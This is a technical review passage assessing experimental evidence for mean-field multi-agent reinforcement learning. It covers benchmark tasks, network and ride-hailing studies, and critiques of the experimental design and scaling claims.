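Many of the theorems' bounds are too loose to predict how a mean-field method will perform with a hundred or a thousand agents, so the evidence that these methods work in practice comes from experiments. Most of the experiments use identical agents in a simulator, and the results often depend as much on the design of the task as on the algorithm.

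### The 2018 tasks

Yang and colleagues tested their mean-action algorithms, MF-Q and MF-AC, on three tasks. Stronger baselines have appeared since, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later papers still reuse the tasks.

In the resource-sharing task, called the Gaussian squeeze, each of $N$ agents picks a whole number from 0 to 9, such as the number of vehicles to send onto a main road. The reward depends on the sum $x$ of these numbers:

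$$G(x) = x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}.$$

The reward peaks at about 423, when $x$ is about 445. The four baselines were independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions that have often led to high rewards, and an actor-critic method whose central critic takes every agent's action as input. With 100 agents, all six algorithms did well. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC still learned, but the baselines did not.

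Increasing $N$ also changes the task, because the target stays at 400. The next table shows the results when agents choose at random.

| Agents | Average sum under random play | Expected reward, share of maximum | Average action needed for the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 98% | 4.4 |
| 500 | 2,250 | below 10⁻²⁵ | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.4 |

With 100 agents, random play is already nearly optimal, so there is almost nothing to learn. With 500, agents that start by acting at random receive practically no reward, and the reward exceeds 1 percent of its maximum only if the average action falls below about 1.7. The larger tests therefore also measure whether an algorithm happens to explore low-numbered actions. If the target and the width of the reward peak had grown in proportion to $N$, random play would have been nearly optimal at every size.

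MF-Q also has an advantage in information. An agent's own action and the mean action of the others determine $x$ exactly, so its Q-function has the inputs that the reward depends on. Independent learners observe only their own actions, and the central critic has to learn that the reward depends only on the sum of the actions.

The second task is based on the Ising model of a magnet, in which each site on a lattice points up or down and tends to align with its four neighbours. Yang and colleagues made this a game for 400 agents on a 20×20 grid, a larger version of their nine-agent example. They measured the difference between the numbers of agents choosing up and down, divided by 400, which is 1 when everyone agrees and near 0 when there is no clear majority. They also simulated the same magnet with a Monte Carlo method, which flips random sites and accepts or rejects each flip according to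 its energy. The two methods gave nearly the same curve of this measure against temperature, and in both the alignment broke down at a temperature of about 1.2.

Agreement with the simulation is a good but narrow check that the algorithm is correct. As in the nine-agent example, an agent needs only ten Q-values. Once these equal the true rewards, MF-Q's rule for choosing actions is a standard Monte Carlo rule for the Ising model, except that all agents update at once. The agreement therefore mainly shows that MF-Q learned the ten values correctly.

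The Ising task also shows that the choice of neighbourhood matters. If agents responded to the average of the whole population instead of their four neighbours, a large group with the rewards of the nine-agent example would stay ordered up to a temperature of 2. In the exact solution for an infinite lattice, order disappears at about 1.13. At a temperature of 1.5, about 89 percent of agents would agree if they responded to the population average, while the infinite lattice has no majority.

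In the third task, two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. An agent gets a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one, and small penalties for moving, attacking empty cells and being hit. Each algorithm trained for 2,000 rounds against itself, and the trained armies then fought 2,000 rounds against each other. MF-Q beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC beat an ordinary actor-critic. But the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic methods mattered more than using the mean action, since independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC.

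Each mean-field method had almost the same settings as its counterpart, so the comparison is less confounded than in the Gaussian squeeze. The methods ranked the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. An advantage that already appears with eight agents probably comes from knowing what nearby agents are doing rather than from the accuracy of averages in large populations. Yang and colleagues excluded the central-critic baseline from the battles because its input cannot shrink when agents die.

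### Senders on a shared data link

The traffic experiment in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, by Gu and colleagues, simulates data packets sent over a network link. Each sender has a queue of packets and chooses how many to send in each round. The link can carry 0.4 packets per sender per round. If the average sending rate $F$ exceeds 0.4, each sender loses its packets with probability $(F-0.4)/F$ and must send them again. A sender's reward increases with packets delivered and decreases with delays and losses.

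Gu and colleagues trained the algorithm on a simulator of the infinite population, using a grid with 0.1 spacing and one sample per grid point. They then applied the learned policy to populations of 5 to 100 senders, in steps of five. They averaged each evaluation over 500 starting states and repeated the experiments 20 times.

Deep PPQ, a reinforcement learning method designed for internet congestion, performed best with fewer than 35 senders. Its performance fell as the number of senders grew, and the mean-field method led with more than 40 (the paper's abstract says 50). The mean-field method also beat an earlier mean-field Q-learning algorithm and PCC-VIVACE, in which each sender adjusts its own rate. With at least 65 senders, the mean-field method earned about 1.4 when it interpolated between grid points, compared with 1.07 when it used only the nearest one.

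This pattern fits the theory, since the mean-field approximation improves with $N$ while the joint problem gets harder. But the crossover at about 40 senders applies only to this comparison. More training for Deep PPQ could move it, and the mean-field learner had a simulator that returned the exact next distribution. The problem also had to be tiny because the algorithm samples the whole grid, whose size grows exponentially with $d$.

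The paper's theorem does not cover this task. When $F$ is just above 0.4, moving a small share of senders from sending nothing to sending one packet raises the loss probability by 2.5 times that share, so the Lipschitz constant $L_P$ is at least 1.25. The theorem requires $\gamma(1+2L_P) < 1$, but with the experiment's discount factor of 0.5, the left-hand side is at least 1.75. The method works here without the guarantee, which suggests that the cap on the discount factor is stricter than necessary for many tasks.

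### Taxi and ride-hailing data

*Efficient Ridesharing Order Dispatching with Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses data from DiDi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company, to decide which driver takes which order. Its mean action is the number of drivers arriving in a neighbourhood divided by the number of orders available to the driver there. Only the critic uses this ratio, so after training each driver can act on its own observations alone.

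The first simulator divides a city into hexagons and has about 7,000 drivers. The table gives results relative to assigning orders at random.

| Method | Total daily income | Share of orders served |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trips first | −4.60% | +3.15% |
| Highest fares first | +4.78% | −6.21% |
| Independent learners | +6.27% | +4.67% |
| Mean-field learners | +7.78% | +5.35% |

Mean-field learners earned about 1.4 percent more than independent ones. The reward design may matter more, because in a separate test with less training data, independent learners earned 2.6 percentage points more when their reward included a bonus for trips to areas with unmet demand.

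The second simulator uses exact coordinates and 9,000 drivers, and it allows riders to cancel while they wait. The main baseline was a central algorithm that matches all waiting drivers and orders to minimise pick-up distance. Mean-field learners earned 0.32 percent more than this algorithm if cancellations are ignored and 0.06 percent more if they are counted, but took 5.5 percent longer to arrive. The test covered three weekdays, and the central algorithm was not designed to maximise income, so this is very weak evidence that the mean-field method dispatches better.

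Other studies cover repositioning, or deciding where empty vehicles should wait or search. In *Reward Design for Driver Repositioning Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shou and Di (2020) let drivers learn with a mean-field actor-critic, then searched for a fee or toll that improves the outcome for the whole city.

The first test of the method was a small problem that can be solved by hand. A hundred drivers choose between one area with 50 requests worth \$10 each and another with 20 requests worth \$4.90 each. Without a fee, all the drivers go to the first area and the 20 requests in the second go unserved. A fee that rises with oversupply can send 20 drivers to the second area. On an objective that combines service and low fees, the learned solution scored 0.90 and the exact one 0.93, compared with 0.83 without a fee.

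The shortfall arises partly because drivers choose independently, as agents do in the task-splitting games. If each driver picks the second area with probability 0.2, the number who go there typically differs from 20 by about four. On average, this leaves about 1.6 of the 70 requests unserved, even though the expected split is perfect.

The larger study uses New York taxi trips from May 2014, during the evening peak. It includes 12,000 yellow taxis and 5,000 green ones. The green taxis are not allowed to pick up passengers in much of Manhattan, so Shou and Di treat yellow and green taxis as two types of agent with separate networks. A toll of \$5.10 for entering the central business district reduced the share of taxis there from 32 to 26 percent. It also sent more passengers to the subway, where extra crowding rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent. Together these changes improved the planners' objective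 by 7.9 percent.

That figure measures the benefit of the toll, not of the mean-field method, since the study doesn't compare the method with any other learning algorithm. The figure also depends on how the planners weigh taxis against subway crowding. Halving the weight on taxis lowers the best toll to \$4.20, and giving taxis more than half of the total weight raises it to around \$10, the highest toll considered. Training the drivers for a single toll took about 38 hours on one graphics processor.

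In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) model locations more finely than earlier work, sending vehicles to exact coordinates in a simulation of Shenzhen while guaranteeing a minimum level of service across the city. Their method handles tens of thousands of vehicles and needs no retraining when the fleet size changes. They report that training takes about as long as a linear-programming method takes to compute its decisions, and that their policies beat standard benchmarks on fleet use, requests served and pick-up distance. They call it an open challenge to derive theoretical bounds when demand is random and affects many vehicles at once.

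*Multistage Contextual Optimization for Vehicle Repositioning* (2026) plans with vehicle counts without using reinforcement learning. Its method divides New York into eight regions and sets how many idle vehicles to move between them every five minutes. Its tests cover 20 days in April 2026. Such methods are a natural baseline for mean-field learners, which also plan with aggregate numbers instead of individual vehicles.

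All of these studies evaluate their policies in simulators, and none documents a mean-field policy running on a real fleet. In DiDi's first simulator, simulated income had a correlation of 0.985 with historical income, but its drivers go online and offline according to historical patterns, regardless of what they earn. A real dispatch rule that lowered some drivers' pay could change how many of them work, and the fit to past income does not measure that effect.

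### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) revisits the three tasks from 2018 with 100 to 10,000 agents. Its algorithm, MF-Diffuser, learns offline, from recorded episodes instead of new trials. It trains a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into realistic examples, to generate good trajectories for the agents. To save computation, it starts with a few representative agents and adds the rest in stages.

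The table shows results for 1,000 agents and recordings of half-trained MF-Q agents. Random play scores 0 and fully trained MF-Q scores 100. The table includes MF-Diffuser and seven of the nine baselines.

| Method | Ising model | Battle | Gaussian squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF-Diffuser | 87.9 | 75.8 | 83.5 |
| MF-CDMs-RL, another mean-field diffusion model | 84.6 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Offline MF-Q | 83.5 | 62.1 | 71.6 |
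| Oryx, a sequence model with a mean-field critic | 82.0 | 65.4 | 76.5 |
| DoF, diffusion split by agent | 78.8 | 54.1 | 52.8 |
| MADiff, diffusion with attention between agents | 64.2 | 42.4 | 54.0 |
| Diffusion over all agents jointly | 58.7 | 37.6 | 49.2 |
| OMAR with a mean-action critic | 53.1 | 52.4 | 41.3 |

Over five seeds, MF-Diffuser beat the next-best method by 3 to 7 points, with standard errors of roughly 1 to 2 points, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. It came first in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and data quality. However, a mean-field component is not enough for good results, since OMAR had one and came last on two of the three tasks. Oryx needed substantial changes to run with this many agents, as its original tests went up to only 50.

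MF-Q produced the recordings, and its performance defines a score of 100, so the table cannot show how good MF-Q is. The baselines also omit MAPPO, the multi-agent version of the PPO algorithm. MAPPO learns from new trials and did well with a shared network in StarCraft.

Recent studies of drone swarms do not fill this gap. *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* (2025) tests MAPPO without a mean-field method. MAPPO matched the study's baseline with up to five drones, did slightly worse with seven and clearly worse with nine. *Occupation-Measure Mean-Field Control* (2026) steers a simulated swarm around obstacles with a mean-field model, but computes the solution by optimisation rather than learning from experience. The two studies use different tasks, so their results do not show which approach is better.

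Ordinary algorithms sometimes work in large populations. *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains 10 to 500 identical agents in a model economy, using four standard algorithms. TD3 and DDPG did worse than the other two at every size and could not learn stably in large populations. As in the 2018 battles, the choice of algorithm made a large difference, so a single failed baseline is weak evidence that a task needs a mean-field method.

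*Bench-MFG* (2026) offers a common set of tasks for stationary mean-field games, which should make such comparisons easier. Until now, researchers have often chosen their own tasks, many of them small. Carmona and Laurière, for instance, test their algorithms on the four-state cybersecurity model and on problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

### Seeds, baselines and population sizes

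Studies also differ in how often they repeat an experiment and in how strong a rival they choose.

| Task | Agents | Repetition | Strongest rival without a mean field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian squeeze, 2018 | 100 to 1,000 | Not stated | Central critic or independent learners |
| Battle, 2018 | 64 per side | 2,000 battles, number of training runs not stated | Independent Q-learning |
| Shared data link | 5 to 100 | 20 repeats | Deep PPQ |
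| Order dispatch, hexagons | About 7,000 | 5 seeds in testing | Independent learners |
| Order dispatch, coordinates | 9,000 | Not stated | Central matching |
| Offline tests, 2026 | 100 to 10,000 | 5 seeds | DoF or MADiff |

Repeated tests of a trained model don't measure how much results vary between training runs. With 2,000 battles, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 1.1 percentage points, but this applies only to the two armies that fought. A second training run could produce a better or worse army. In the first dispatch simulator, the five seeds all test the stored model that did best in training, so the very small error margins, often 0.01 percentage points, also leave out this variation.

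Nearly all of these tasks are symmetric by construction: the senders on the data link are identical, as are the members of each army and the drivers within each type. Yardim and He's tests, which deliberately use uneven agents, are a rare exception. The symmetric tasks can show how well an algorithm exploits interchangeable agents, but not how often real agents are interchangeable.

Training at one population size and testing at another is a more direct test of the mean-field idea, because a policy that depends only on shares should still work when the population size changes. The data-link experiment does this by training on the infinite population, and Jusup and colleagues rely on the same property when the fleet size changes. This transfer has limits. Ma and colleagues' agents did well in battles somewhat larger than those they had trained for but poorly in much larger ones.

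It is difficult to change $N$ without changing anything else. The Gaussian squeeze keeps its target fixed, which makes the task much harder as $N$ grows. The 45×45 battle grid in *Mean-Field Diffuser* has only 2,025 cells, so 10,000 agents need a larger map or must share cells. *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in a test against MAPPO with 2 to 128 agents. It enlarges the grid so that each agent always has about 50 cells, and gives every population size roughly the same total of two billion agent moves. But agents travel farther on larger grids, so episodes lengthen from 20 steps to 160. A drop in performance could therefore come from the longer horizon rather than the number of agents.

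### Observed scaling and the theorems

The approximation theorems predict that the error from treating a population as infinite shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ under suitable conditions. In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, returns rise with $N$ and level off above about 5,000 agents, while methods that model all agents jointly get worse beyond 500. The paper attributes the levelling off to the error of the trained network, which adding agents does not reduce.

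This fits the theorem, but it would also fit other rates. Suppose the network causes a constant loss of 15 points and the finite population causes another 10 points at $N = 100$. At 1,000 agents, the total loss would be 18.2 points if the finite-population loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and 16 points if it shrinks like $1/N$. The standard deviations between seeds are 1.3 to 2.6 points, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart.

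The paper also measures exploitability using three learned deviations, which gives only a lower bound because a better deviation may exist. The reported values, all at 10,000 agents, are below 0.02 for the Ising model and the Gaussian squeeze and below 0.05 for the battle. Each value is the gain from deviating divided by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $H$ the planning horizon. But a discounted gain cannot exceed $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. With the battle's horizon of 100, any policy would therefore score at most 0.02, so a value below 0.05 is uninformative. The Ising result is more meaningful because its horizon is one step.

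The paper predicts that the loss grows at most like $H^2$ with the horizon $H$, assuming that errors do not build up strongly from step to step. The fitted exponents are 1.92 for the battle and 2.06 for a multi-step version of the Gaussian squeeze. Each fit uses only the horizons 25, 50 and 100, because the loss reaches a floor or a ceiling at shorter and longer ones. Within this range, the results are evidence against exponential growth. But the fit does not isolate the error of the mean-field approximation, because the population size is always 1,000 and a longer horizon also gives the network more opportunities to make mistakes.

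These results do not contradict the impossibility proofs, which concern populations that amplify small imbalances. The Ising rewards could test that case if, over many steps, agents responded to the whole population's average from the step before. At a temperature of 1, a small imbalance would roughly double at each step. An infinite population that started evenly split would stay that way, whereas a population of 10,000 would typically have about 98 percent of its agents on one side within about ten steps. The 2026 tests use the Ising model with a horizon of one step, so this failure cannot appear in them.
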